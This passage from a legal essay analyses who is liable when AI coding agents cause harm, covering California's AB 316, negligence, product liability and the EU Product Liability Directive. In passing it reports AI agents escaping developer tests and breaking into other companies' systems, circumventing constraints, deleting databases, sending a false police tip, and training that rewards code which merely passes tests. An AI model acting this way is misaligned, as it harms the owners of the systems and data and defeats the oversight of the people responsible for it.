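California has put part of this view into statute. Section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, which began as Assembly Bill 316 and took effect on 1 January 2026, stops defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy. It applies to defendants who "developed, modified, or used" the AI (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*), which covers the model developer, the vendor, the booking company and even the engineer.

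The legislature's main example was Air Canada, whose chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02. The Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025) reports no known case in which a defendant won with such a defence, so losing the defence made little practical difference to defendants.

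TechNet, a technology industry group, warned that the bill might impose strict liability. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025) correctly responded that the bill did not change the basis for liability. The patients would still have to prove negligence. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce later objected, more persuasively, that judges might read the ban as excluding any evidence about an AI system. In September 2025 the Senate added wording that preserves every other defence, including evidence on causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of "any other person or entity".

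In May, the Assembly committee quoted an analysis saying that the bill sought to stop defendants from arguing that an AI acted unforeseeably. With this amendment, the final law seems to let them argue something very similar, so judges in coding agent cases will have to distinguish the forbidden defense that the AI acted autonomously from the permitted defense that nobody could have expected the error.

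*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) explains why the permitted plea, that the user couldn't foresee the harm, could succeed. An agent may make hundreds of decisions after a single prompt, and its user can't foresee them all. The paper adds that this argument weakens as the dangers become widely known. Bloomberg Law's 2026 article already describes agents introducing flaws that could expose any shopper's orders to strangers, much like the booking company's flaw.

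The other surviving defences depend on the facts. The company might show that the thief got in with a stolen administrator's password, so the missing check did not cause the harm. It might also ask the jury to assign part of the fault to the vendor. AB 316 therefore supports only part of the deployer view, because it stops the booking company from blaming the agent but still lets it blame the company that built the agent.

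### Is human review a fair demand?

Kolt (2026) doubts that monitoring will work for agents that make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale. Suppose a careful reviewer reads 300 lines of code an hour, and an engineer runs three agents that each write 2,000 lines a day. Reading all of it would take 20 hours a day. Blycha and colleagues describe professionals as trapped, because the law increasingly expects them to use automated tools while holding them responsible for more output than they can control.

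But the deployer decides how many agents to run and how much of their work to release. If using agents saves it a programmer's salary, it can spend some of that money on checking their work. It can also check code without reading it. Testing the booking page with two accounts takes ten minutes, however much code is behind it. Anyone can see what the page does without the check, even though nobody may be able to explain why the model left it out.

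A harder problem is that people trust fluent code. An agent's work is usually tidy and comes with a confident summary, so a reviewer may relax in a way they wouldn't with a trainee's messy draft. Most of Anthropic's testers let a plainly dangerous command through. Companies can know about this weakness, and a reasonable one plans for it, even if it may seem unfair to demand vigilance that most people can't keep up. It can run the two-account test automatically before every release and give the riskiest changes to a second person who has time to read them. A hurried approval click should count as only weak evidence of care.

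In *Who is liable for code written by LLMs?*, on the ploeh blog, the programmer Mark Seemann expects individual engineers to be blamed. He predicts that vendors will say they never intended the system to run unsupervised, and that managers will say they only lead. His example is a Volkswagen engineer who went to prison over the emissions scandal, but that engineer took part in deliberate cheating, so the case is a poor guide to liability for honest oversights. In a negligence claim, the employer normally pays for an engineer's carelessness, and a manager's impossible quota is further evidence against the company.

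Many deployers can't read code, and the usual reply is that someone who can't check the work should not release it. *Wells v. Cooper* supports this, since the judges said that a householder should leave some dangerous jobs to an expert. The Justice Speakers Institute also says that users can be negligent when they rely on AI beyond their competence. Courts already apply the same reasoning to lawyers. Chambers reports that in 2025 a Georgia court imposed the maximum penalty of $2,500 on a lawyer after 11 of the 15 citations in a brief turned out to be invented.

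The reply works well for citations, because a lawyer can look up each case and confirm that it exists. But nobody can be certain that a program has no vulnerabilities, and professional programmers release imperfectly checked software every day. A rule that required certainty would ban nearly all software, so the rule can only require the checks that competent people would make.

This view also assumes that deployers know when a task is beyond their competence. The dentist who builds a booking page over a weekend knows that patients' records are sensitive. A florist who collects names and delivery addresses has much less warning, especially if the vendor advertised that no technical knowledge was needed. In that case, more of the blame belongs with the vendor.

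Human review may also become less important as the tools improve. Ayres and Balkin, writing about false statements by chatbots, expected that users might one day reasonably rely on some models without checking their output. Bloomberg Law quotes Anthropic as saying that its automated security reviews should "complement, not replace" manual ones, and a deployer who ignores that advice is in a weak position. But if automated reviewers come to catch more flaws than people do, a court should ask whether the deployer used one and give less weight to whether a person read every line.

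None of this helps the booking company much. It had one page to check, its engineer could read code, and the test that would have exposed the flaw didn't require reading any. Because it failed to test, it should lose in a state that recognises a duty to protect stored data, though it might win elsewhere even if it was careless. If it loses, it can still ask the jury to put some of the fault on the vendor, whose agent checked that visitors had logged in but not whose records they were opening.

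## The view that AI companies owe reasonable care in building and releasing agents

To shift some of the fault to the vendor, the booking company would have to show that the vendor, or the model developer behind it, was careless too. Negligence law already allows that argument. The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan gives the fullest defence of relying on negligence law in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He points out that negligence is the only kind of tort (a civil wrong that leads to damages) that clearly applies to AI developers today. Most legal scholars who have written about AI liability want to replace or supplement negligence with something stricter, but Ramakrishnan would keep it and have courts improve it.

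### Negligence against the alternatives

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that an AI company would pay for all the harm its model causes while earning only part of the value it creates. If a model taught programming so well that one pupil learned to break into a crypto wallet, Ramakrishnan thinks hardly any court would make the developer pay for the theft, and a developer that expected to pay would limit what its model teaches everyone. The same reasoning applies to code that most people would use innocently but a few would misuse. Under negligence, the developer pays only if supplying the code was unjustified.

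Defenders of strict liability answer that the government could subsidise useful activities. He replies that a general subsidy wouldn't help, because the developer would still gain by blocking any particular answer that might lead to a claim. The subsidy would have to reward specific capabilities in specific circumstances, and no legislature is likely to enact such a subsidy.

This argument is weaker for coding agents than for free chatbots. A vendor that expected to pay damages for stolen records could raise its subscription price, and customers who gain enough from the agent would keep paying. The argument is strongest where the people who benefit pay nothing, such as the users of a free model or of an open-source library that an agent has repaired.

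Strict liability also works badly when the harm would bankrupt the company. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause a $200 billion disaster and can choose among three safety programmes. Since the developer can't lose more than $5 billion, a 1% chance of disaster costs it $50 million on average but costs society $2 billion. The table uses his figures to show the price of each programme plus the developer's expected loss, assuming that a developer that meets the court's standard of care pays no damages.

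| Safety programme | Price ($m) | Chance of disaster | Developer's total under strict liability ($m) | Total under negligence if courts demand the advanced programme ($m) | Total under negligence if courts demand the comprehensive programme ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 75 | 50 | 75 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 205 | 200 | 200 |

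Under strict liability, the developer buys the basic programme. Under negligence, it buys the advanced programme if courts require it, which supports his argument. But the comprehensive programme is best for society, and if courts require that one, the developer does better to buy the basic programme and risk bankruptcy. On these figures, negligence improves on strict liability only if the care courts require is fairly cheap.

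The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that negligence covers only failures to take precautions, so a company isn't liable for negligence when it releases a model whose dangers nobody knows how to prevent. Ramakrishnan thinks this misreads the law, because releasing the model can itself be careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company's duty of care can require it to warn about a danger, strengthen its warnings or take the drug off the market. Ramakrishnan also found no AI company that had defended itself in court by calling its model's behaviour unpredictable. The companies say they took reasonable precautions.

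Product liability applies to products that a company sells or distributes, so it would not cover a model that escapes from its developer's own tests, as one of OpenAI's did before it broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. It also focuses the jury on the design of the finished product, when the complaint may be that the company tested too little or that its staff ignored warning signs. Ramakrishnan is open to product liability as a supplement.

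He is more sceptical of vicarious liability, which would make the company pay when the model behaved carelessly. His example is a chatbot that relies on bad advice about mushrooms from a database its developer supplied. A coding agent that sensibly follows an insecure template from its vendor raises the same difficulty, since only the vendor acted unreasonably.

### What care would involve, from training to repair

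No court has yet defined reasonable care for a coding agent, but how companies build and run these agents gives some idea of what a jury might expect. Where the model developer and the vendor are separate companies, the developer is responsible for training the model, and the vendor for most other parts of building and running the agent.

Developers train models to program partly by having them attempt many solutions and reinforcing those that reach a result a computer can verify. If the only check is whether the code passes its tests, this training rewards code like the booking page, which passed. A careful developer would also check the attempts for common security flaws and forbidden shortcuts. Ramakrishnan quotes a 2026 report by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, in which AI companies said they had seen models circumvent constraints and take "reckless excessive measures" to finish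 difficult tasks. After that report, a developer can hardly claim that such behaviour is unforeseeable.

Before release, the vendor can have the agent build many pages that show private records, then test whether one user can open another's. It can also spread the cost of this testing over all its customers. In a hypothetical example, an agent writes 500,000 such pages a year, and 2% of them fail to check that the user owns the record. A $2 million programme of testing and retraining would cut that share to 1%, which means 5,000 fewer flawed pages. If one flaw in 200 gets past the customers' own tests and leads to a theft costing $200,000, the programme prevents 25 thefts and $5 million in losses. Under the Hand formula, the vendor should pay for the programme, even though no single customer could justify the expense.

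Default permissions matter more for direct harm. Anthropic reports that users approve nearly all permission prompts, so no vendor can reasonably treat a prompt as enough protection for a live database. A safer default blocks the agent from live systems and stored passwords until someone deliberately grants access.

Warnings are easy to give, but general ones achieve little. The booking company's engineer would have learned nothing new from advice to review all output. With a note that the agent had checked logins but not ownership, the engineer would have known exactly what to test. A vendor that advertises to people who can't read code can't expect a warning about code review to protect them.

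A vendor that runs the model on its own servers can watch for signs of trouble, such as an agent probing another company's login page, and cut off access. Developers lose this ability once they let anyone download a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Testing before release therefore matters more for these models, though a jury should also consider the benefits of open release, including independent safety research.

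Once customers report a failure, the company knows about the risk and has less excuse for not addressing it. It could retrain the model or add a line about ownership checks to the instructions the model receives with every task. Neither step repairs code the agent has already written, so promptly notifying existing customers may do the most good. If the company can't fix a serious fault, the reasoning in *Lance v. Wyeth* suggests that it may have to withdraw the feature.

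### A wider duty for conduct that would be a crime

Negligence law rarely compensates purely financial loss, so if an agent defrauds a stranger of her savings, the developer usually owes her no duty, even if the developer did little or no testing. Ramakrishnan also gives a security example, in which a model repeatedly enters a company's online database without damaging anything, but the company spends a lot of money investigating and protecting itself. The federal hacking statute might prohibit a person from entering the database this way, but the company has no remedy in tort.

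He argues that courts should recognise a duty to take care not to release agents that do what would be an intentional tort or a crime if a human did it. He thinks a general duty to prevent financial loss would go too far, since it could apply to a programming teacher whose pupil later commits fraud. He supports the narrower duty because AI developers have promised governments that they will guard against such behaviour, most people already expect them to, and victims depend on their care. He adds that developers made these agents, whereas an employer only hires its staff.

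The closest precedent he offers is *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court let a fraud victim sue an investment bank for failing to supervise the employee responsible, although the loss was purely financial. The comparison is imperfect because a bank can supervise its staff every day, while a developer can't supervise a model that someone else has downloaded. It works better for a vendor that runs the agent on its own servers.

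This reform would help the owner of a database that an agent broke into, but not the dental patients, because a programmer who forgets an ownership check commits no crime.

### The malfunction rule

Even where a duty exists, a claimant normally needs internal documents, and an expert who can explain them, to show what the company did wrong. Ramakrishnan worries that many suitable experts used to work for the AI companies, may still own shares in them, or need their permission to test models. Under his malfunction rule, proof that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way would be enough to get the claimant to a jury, which could find the company careless without further evidence but wouldn't have to. In a stronger version, the company would lose unless it proved it had been careful.

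The rule builds on *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets a jury infer carelessness from an accident that doesn't normally happen without it. In the classic English case, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a passer-by. The suggested definitions of a malfunction are behaviour that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a human did it, behaviour that defeats a clear safety expectation, or behaviour that goes against the developer's own specific intentions.

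The Australian gym case, in which an agent allegedly broke into reservation software to get its user into a full class, fits these definitions well. A person who did the same would probably have committed a crime, and nobody expects an agent that books classes to do it. The dental booking page is a poor fit because people know that agents make mistakes, even if they may hope for secure code. The vendor presumably didn't intend the omission, but if that were enough, nearly every bug would count as a malfunction.

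The failure is also much weaker evidence of carelessness. A malfunction is strong evidence of a careless vendor only if careless vendors' agents malfunction far more often than careful vendors' agents. Suppose, for illustration, that one of five vendors is careless and all five do the same amount of business.

| | Agent breaks into another's system | Agent omits an ownership check |
|---|---|---|
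| Careful vendor | 1 in 10 million tasks | 1 in 100 pages |
| Careless vendor | 10 in 10 million tasks | 2 in 100 pages |
| Chance that the vendor was careless, given the failure | 71% | 33% |

For every ten break-ins by the careless vendor's agent, the four careful vendors' agents commit four in total, so ten of every 14 break-ins come from carelessness. Only two of every six missing ownership checks do. A claimant has to show that carelessness is more likely than not, so a jury could reasonably infer it from a break-in but not from a missing check. The real rates are uncertain, and if good testing turned out to eliminate missing checks almost entirely, a missing check would be much stronger evidence of carelessness.

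The gym's loss is mostly financial, so it would still need the wider duty as well as the malfunction rule. The vendor could answer that the user had switched off the agent's safeguards or told it to get into the class by any means.

### Lawsuits in place of new rules

In autumn 2026, members of the Trump administration and its allies argued that liability can keep AI companies careful. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee on 15 September that "the best way to guarantee safety" is to make AI's creators "liable for what they build and generate", according to FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* (2026). *Bring On the AI Lawsuits* (Uren, 2026) recounts his complaint that the companies were instead asking for liability shields or for antitrust waivers that would let them coordinate on safety. The headline of *If AI is going to destroy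 humanity* (Pringle, 2026) includes the quotation "We cannot absolve you of responsibility".

Former White House AI chief David Sacks wanted product liability to discipline AI companies and opposed a system of government approval (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He also thought the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). By October, he was arguing that existing liability laws work better than new rules.

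Uren thinks the recent hacking incidents look like foreseeable failures that reasonable controls would have prevented. If so, they are the kind of case negligence law can handle, provided the victims can overcome the limits on recovering financial losses.

*Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises legal experts' doubts about existing law, as reported by Bloomberg. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own, and it is unclear whether the model's builder or the business using it should pay. Weil warned that nobody may be liable under current law when an agent does something that would be a crime if a person did it. The wider duty is meant to fill roughly this gap. Bessent's formula also leaves open whether a careful company should pay. Under existing law it mostly wouldn't have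 to, and a careless one may also avoid liability if the loss is purely financial.

Others support liability but don't accept it as a reason to avoid regulation. The AI critic Gary Marcus makes this argument in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (2026), and quotes the investor Mark Cuban's reply to Sacks that somebody must still pass new laws or work out how the current ones apply to AI. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, broke with the White House by calling for new AI regulation at a hearing on 30 September, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). He and the Democrat Chris Murphy have proposed making developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills, which would write a negligence standard into statute.

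Ramakrishnan's views used to be closer to those of Bessent and Sacks. In a 2024 newspaper article, he called tort law the best way to regulate AI and thought detailed regulation might be premature, because highly dangerous capabilities hadn't yet emerged. He now says these capabilities are emerging and that liability alone won't be enough.

### The incentive not to look

One reason for this change is that a company can fare worse in a lawsuit for having studied its own risks. If a vendor tests its agent and finds that 2% of pages lack ownership checks, claimants can use the report to show that the agent causes such flaws and that the vendor knew, which may expose it to punitive damages. A vendor that never ran the test has no such report to hand over. Makers of other dangerous products have the same incentive not to test, but regulators often require them to. Ramakrishnan finds the problem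 especially worrying for AI because society depends so heavily on the companies to discover the risks.

He accepts the reply that a careful company can show the jury its tests, but the same records also help claimants. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after a chatbot allegedly encouraged him, accuses OpenAI of cutting months of planned safety testing to one week and overruling staff who objected. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly. Whoever is right, a company's lawyers might conclude from such a case that staff should put fewer objections in writing.

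Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability would not solve the problem, even though the company would pay whether or not it had been careful. Evidence of what the company knew would still increase punitive damages, and the company would have even more reason to avoid creating proof that its model caused harm. For example, a developer that publishes its model's weights keeps no record of how people use it, so the victims of a cyberattack may never prove which model the attacker used. Unlike strict liability, negligence can offset this advantage by counting the choice of a riskier kind of release against the developer.

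The problem is probably less serious for introduced vulnerabilities than for direct harm. Failing to run an easy, obvious test is itself careless, and outsiders can run many of the tests themselves. Anyone with a subscription can ask an agent to write a thousand web pages and count the missing security checks. But outsiders can't see near misses on a company's own systems, and the company can easily keep quiet about them.

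Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures impose extra damages on a company that loses a case if it failed to look for the harm, kept quiet about it, or hired no independent investigators. After a catastrophe, the company's officers and directors could owe damages personally. He doubts that even this would be enough, and wants laws that require AI companies to investigate their risks and give independent parties the power to check.

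The White House has moved a little in that direction. Stanciuc reports that on 9 October its Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm, and warned them against "delayed notification". Anthropic had just disclosed that its models sent a false tip to the police during testing. The warning suggests that the administration doesn't expect the threat of lawsuits alone to make companies disclose such incidents.

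### The vendor's share in the booking case

The patients would have a weak claim against the vendor. It never held their records, and a forgotten check falls outside the wider duty. They would also have to prove that the vendor trained or tested the agent carelessly, and one missing check doesn't prove that, even under the malfunction rule. The booking company would face the same problem of proof when it asked the jury to assign part of the fault to the vendor.

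A jury could still find the vendor careless if its own records showed that its testers had found ownership checks missing from one page in fifty, that a $2 million programme would have halved the rate, and that the vendor did nothing and advertised the agent's code as secure. Causation would be a close question, because the programme would have had only an even chance of preventing any particular flaw, though Ramakrishnan notes that courts are often lenient about causation when the carelessness is clear. Even if the vendor paid a share, the booking company should bear most of the loss, because it skipped the simple test that would have exposed the flaw.

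## The view that a coding agent is a product and its seller answers for defects

To win a negligence claim against the vendor, the patients would have to prove what its staff did wrong. Someone hurt by an exploding bottle has an easier task, because under product liability a company that makes or sells a defective product is liable for the harm the defect causes, and most of the argument in court is about the bottle. Some legal scholars want courts to treat AI agents the same way, and EU law will largely do so for software that goes on the market after 9 December 2026.

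Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, presents AI as the latest in a series of technologies that judges have adapted product liability to. In the nineteenth century, victims could generally sue only the business that sold them the product. *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916) let a driver, and in principle an injured pedestrian, sue a careless car manufacturer directly. As mass production spread, courts made manufacturers pay for some defects even if they had taken all reasonable care, and the Restatement (Second) adopted that rule in 1965 as section 402A.

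### Manufacturing, design and warning defects

A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's own design, such as a hairline crack in one bottle out of a million. Liability is strict, so the seller is liable even if the factory was well run. A coding agent would have such a defect if its vendor accidentally released an update without the security instructions written for it. The dental page probably doesn't show one, because the agent worked as the vendor had built it and every other copy would sometimes omit the same check.

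A design defect is a danger that every copy shares. A warning defect is the lack of a reasonable warning about a foreseeable risk. American courts judge both mainly by what was reasonable, so a claimant gains a lot by getting an AI system's mistake classed as a manufacturing defect.

In *Liability for AI Agents*, the Belgian law professor Maarten Herbosch (2025) would class poor training data as a manufacturing defect. If the model is the product, its training data is a kind of raw material, and bad data resembles bad steel. No line of cases supports this yet. The comparison works if an attacker slipped malicious examples into the data, but it works less well for ordinary public code, some of it insecure. Developers train on that code deliberately, so its flaws look like part of the design.

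Mark Geistfeld, who leads the American Law Institute's project on AI liability, worries about the opposite mistake, a "perfection tax", in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* (2026). The Restatement (Third) defines a malfunction as a departure from what the manufacturer intended. An airbag that opens exactly as specified hasn't malfunctioned, even if the passenger is hurt. But AI safeguards are often written as goals, such as "do not crash", so every failure would count as a malfunction. A vendor that told its agent never to omit an ownership check would be strictly liable for each omission, while a vendor that gave no such instruction would not. One of Ramakrishnan's definitions of a malfunction, behaviour against the developer's specific intentions, has the same weakness. Geistfeld would instead ask whether the safeguard performed more dangerously than consumers expect.

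### Two ways to judge a design

Most American courts weigh a design's benefits against its dangers. The Restatement (Third) requires more of claimants, who must show that a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced a foreseeable risk and that leaving it out made the product "not reasonably safe". Sharkey notes that few courts have adopted this test, but a convincing alternative design helps a claimant under either test.

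The patients could propose an agent that creates two test users whenever it writes a page of private records, then tries to open one user's record as the other. Suppose again that the vendor's agent writes 500,000 such pages a year, and that halving the number of missing checks would prevent $5 million in losses. If the built-in test achieves this with $1 of computing per page, it costs $500,000, and the existing design looks defective. But if the test also wrongly blocked one page in five, and each false alarm took an engineer an hour at $80, the false alarms alone would cost $8 million. Security fixes can have serious side effects. *Software Torts and Software Contracts* (Musser 2025) describes a processor flaw that Intel could fix only with a patch that slowed the devices by up to half.

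The alternative may also be a product with no AI in it. Herbosch thinks courts should take that comparison seriously where people already do the job. Courts would then compare a coding agent with a human programmer, who also forgets ownership checks. The agent's speed and lower price count in its favour, so the claimant would need evidence that human programmers make enough fewer mistakes to outweigh those advantages.

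Under the other test, consumer expectations, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The result is clear when an agent wipes a database it was told to leave alone, since hardly anyone expects that. For a missing ownership check, the result depends on who the consumer is. Engineers know that agents write flawed code, but a florist who has read that an agent needs "no technical knowledge" may reasonably expect the finished shop to keep customers' addresses private. The patients, who had never heard of the agent, had no expectations about it.

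Vendors can lower expectations by publishing warnings, and Herbosch suggests that a good enough warning may let the maker of an unsafe agent escape liability. Under the Restatement's stricter commentary, a warning is not a substitute for a reasonably safe design. The warning also has to reach someone who can act on it. A drug company can often warn the doctor instead of the patient, and an agent vendor would similarly warn the engineer. Sharkey adds that the duty to warn continues after the sale.

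### How much this differs from negligence

Herbosch acknowledges that weighing a precaution's cost against the loss it prevents is the Hand formula again. Musser goes further and expects the design test to become an inquiry into how the company developed its software, which negligence already examines.

Still, the evidence would be different. The patients' expert could test the vendor's agent and a rival's agent on the same tasks. If the rival's agent omitted far fewer checks at the same price, the patients would have a good case even without the vendor's internal emails. The vendor couldn't defend itself just by showing that its staff had worked hard.

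Product liability also applies to sellers who did not design the product. A company that puts its own brand on someone else's agent can be liable for selling it, even if the company was not careless. Some states protect such sellers if the victim can sue the manufacturer.

### The arguments for using product liability

Chinmayi Sharma and Benjamin Zipursky argued for applying product liability to software in general in 2023, when the Biden administration was considering new liability rules for insecure software. According to the Strauss Center's *Sharma Discusses Cybersecurity Liability Issues* (2023), they argued that product liability is a better foundation than negligence because it encourages better security and helps courts deal with an industry that knows far more than judges do. They thought vulnerabilities fit the definition of a design defect well, but they didn't think courts could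 make the change without legislation. Musser quotes their advice that legislation should declare software a product and make liability waivers unenforceable. They also wanted Congress to relax the economic loss rule.

Sharkey relies more on the courts, and starts from the example of medicines, which regulators approve after limited trials and which then go to millions of more varied patients. Lawsuits help expose dangers that appear later and give manufacturers a reason to keep looking for them. The United States has no equivalent of drug approval for AI, so Sharkey thinks lawsuits matter even more there while legislators work out the rules. The comparison seems fair for coding agents, since no vendor can anticipate all the software customers will ask for.

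Sharkey also wants courts to ask who could have avoided the harm most cheaply. In the example above, the vendor can build in a test for $1 a page, while an engineer's ten-minute test costs about $20. This favours making the vendor responsible for common, predictable mistakes. But the built-in test catches only half of them, so a company with 40,000 dental records should still run its own test.

Herbosch uses economics to reach a similar result. Victims often don't know that AI is involved, as when a doctor uses it to read a scan, so leaving them with the loss won't make them more careful. The developer chooses the training data and safeguards, understands the system best, and can spread its costs through the price. Herbosch concludes that, in principle, developers should pay for harm even when they are not at fault, with two exceptions.

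One exception is for users who chose to rely on the agent and understood its limits. Herbosch would hold them to a higher standard the better informed they were. The booking company's engineer knew this kind of flaw, so the company would bear much of the loss, and the florist would bear less. However, this exception would give vendors a reason to show users too many warnings. Herbosch recognises that people stop paying attention to frequent warnings, as many engineers already have with permission prompts.

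The other exception is for AI that greatly benefits people who don't pay for it, such as self-driving cars that make the roads safer for everyone. For such AI, Herbosch would use compulsory insurance or subsidies to make society pay part of the cost. The case for such help is weaker for most commercial coding agents, because the businesses that benefit from them already pay for them.

By this measure, current American law falls short. It applies a reasonableness test to most AI mistakes, and product liability doesn't cover purely financial losses. Herbosch therefore wants to reclassify bad training data and apply the alternative-design test strictly.

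### Is an agent a product or a service?

Many American courts have refused to treat software as a product. Reed Smith's *Courts Redefining Software as Product Generates New Risks* explains that software is intangible, that suppliers usually license it instead of selling it, and that its failures look like bad service or a broken contract. Lubin's 50-state survey in *On Software Bugs and Legal Bugs* found that states define products inconsistently and that courts disagree about cloud software in particular. This complicates treating coding agents as products, since most depend on a model running on the developer's servers. Herbosch accepts that an AI system looks most like a service when its maker runs it and charges for the output, but still expects courts to call agents products.

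Sharkey would ask whether the supplier mass-produces the software and exposes many people to the same risk, not whether the software has a physical form. A standard agent sold to anyone would be a product, whereas one that a supplier trained on a single law firm's work to imitate the firm's style would be closer to a service. Some courts already reason like this. Bexis (2025), on a blog for lawyers who defend drug and device companies, describes a ruling that mass-marketing an app for profit was enough to make it a product. In a Florida case, a pedestrian hit by a Lyft driver argued that the app's design had distracted the driver. The court let the product claim proceed because Lyft was best placed to control that risk.

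Courts have reached different results, however. A California state court held that social media platforms are not products, partly because each user sees something different. A federal court in the same state examined the features separately and treated several of them, including endless feeds, as products. The mass-market test makes more sense for a coding agent sold by subscription to thousands of companies, because they all use the same model, with the same weaknesses, even though the agent produces different code for each of them.

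### Changes by the user, and the code as output

Companies usually modify an agent by adding instruction files, connecting it to databases and switching off approval prompts. According to an overview by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a software vendor is less likely to be liable if the client has substantially modified the software, and may also have a defence if the defect came from the client's own specifications.

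That defence should succeed if a deployer retrains an open model and removes its safeguards. It is much weaker if the deployer only used a setting that the vendor supplied, since the vendor could foresee that use. Sharkey cites *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), in which the US Supreme Court held that a company selling turbines without asbestos could have a duty to warn about asbestos parts that others added later. The booking company changed nothing important, as its engineer only asked the agent for a page.

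A better objection is that the vendor sold the agent, not the page. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), readers became severely ill after relying on a mushroom guide. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, but it distinguished earlier cases about aeronautical charts, which people use directly as tools. Computer code is more like the chart, because a machine runs it and the user may never read it. But the agent wrote the booking page for one customer, and the Restatement compares custom software to a service.

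The patients could avoid this dispute by challenging the agent's design. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over a chatbot that had allegedly contributed to her child's suicide. According to the UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, the court let a product claim proceed because it concerned the app's design. Bexis adds that the court rejected claims based on what the chatbot had written but accepted those about features such as poor age checks. A claim that the agent wrote a bad page resembles the rejected ones, while a claim that it has no built-in access test resembles the accepted ones. Similarly, if a faulty press stamps cracked brake discs, an injured driver can complain about the press as well as the discs, but must then prove that the press caused the crack and that the brake maker's failure to inspect doesn't excuse the supplier of the press.

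### The thief in the middle

Musser points out that American courts hesitate to call a product defective because a criminal misused it, a problem missing from most debates about software as a product. Courts have rejected product claims over hollow-point bullets that a mass shooter used, fertiliser that terrorists made into a bomb, and Tylenol capsules that someone had poisoned. Exceptions include a Georgia case against Snapchat over a filter that displayed the user's speed and allegedly encouraged dangerous driving. Zipursky himself has written, with John Goldberg, about courts' resistance to holding people liable for enabling someone else's wrongdoing.

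These precedents don't fit hacking perfectly. A bullet that wounds people does what it was made to do, whereas a page that exposes private records to strangers has failed, like a lock that opens with any key. But the precedents still make an introduced vulnerability harder to litigate than direct harm, because there is no criminal to blame when an agent deletes a database by itself.

Musser would adopt Choi's idea of a software profession and allow only people who have a contract with the supplier, or a relationship close to one, to recover damages. That would protect vendors from ruinous claims by strangers, but it would also exclude most victims of agents that break into other people's systems, and probably the dental patients, whose contracts are with their dentists.

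### The EU Product Liability Directive

The EU has settled several of these disputes by legislation. Directive 2024/2853, which replaces rules from 1985, treats software, including AI systems, as a product whether it runs on the customer's computer or in the cloud. Lubin contrasts this with the United States, where courts still apply definitions written for physical goods.

A product is defective under the Directive if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people will foreseeably use the product, whether it keeps learning after release, and the cybersecurity rules that apply to it. Baird (2025) expects breaches of mandatory security rules, including those in the EU Cyber Resilience Act, to become a benchmark for defects. A better product on the market does not by itself prove a defect, so the patients' comparison with a rival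 agent would help them but not decide the case.

The manufacturer remains responsible for what it still controls. If a vendor replaces the model behind its agent and the new model leaks passwords, the vendor can't argue that the agent was safe when the customer subscribed. A manufacturer is also liable for failing to supply necessary security updates. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control becomes a manufacturer too. Unless national law removes the defence, a manufacturer can argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence doesn't cover a missing ownership check, because the flaw is well known.

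If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and the court presumes a defect if the company refuses. The court also presumes a defect if the product breached a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The company can rebut all these presumptions.

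The Directive deals expressly with crime, unlike the American bullet and Tylenol cases. A manufacturer is no less liable to the victim when a third party exploits a vulnerability in its product, and it can't exclude that liability by contract.

The Directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so volunteers who publish such software are not liable under it. If a company builds a volunteer's faulty library into a product it sells, the company is responsible for the fault.

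However, the Directive offers victims of data theft less than it first appears to. Baird describes software vulnerabilities as a possible source of liability "if it leads to harm", but the Directive covers only certain harms to people, so companies can't claim.

| Loss | Covered by the Directive? |
|---|---|
| A thief copies a patient's records | No |
| A patient develops a medically recognised anxiety disorder after the theft | Yes, if the patient proves the link |
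| An agent permanently deletes a hobbyist's family photos | Yes |
| An agent deletes a company's customer database | No, because the data is used for work |
| A business loses sales while its site is down | No |

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. Courts generally can't apply a directive directly against a private company, so claimants in a country that misses the deadline must rely on its old rules. Judges interpret those rules in line with the Directive as far as they can. The Directive does not apply in England.

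The Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people who sue for negligence. Its main idea, as Herbosch describes it, was that a victim who proved fault and harm would not have to prove that the fault caused the harm. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Therefore, if an agent deletes a business's database, neither directive helps the business, and it has to rely on its contract or national negligence law.

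### The AI LEAD Act

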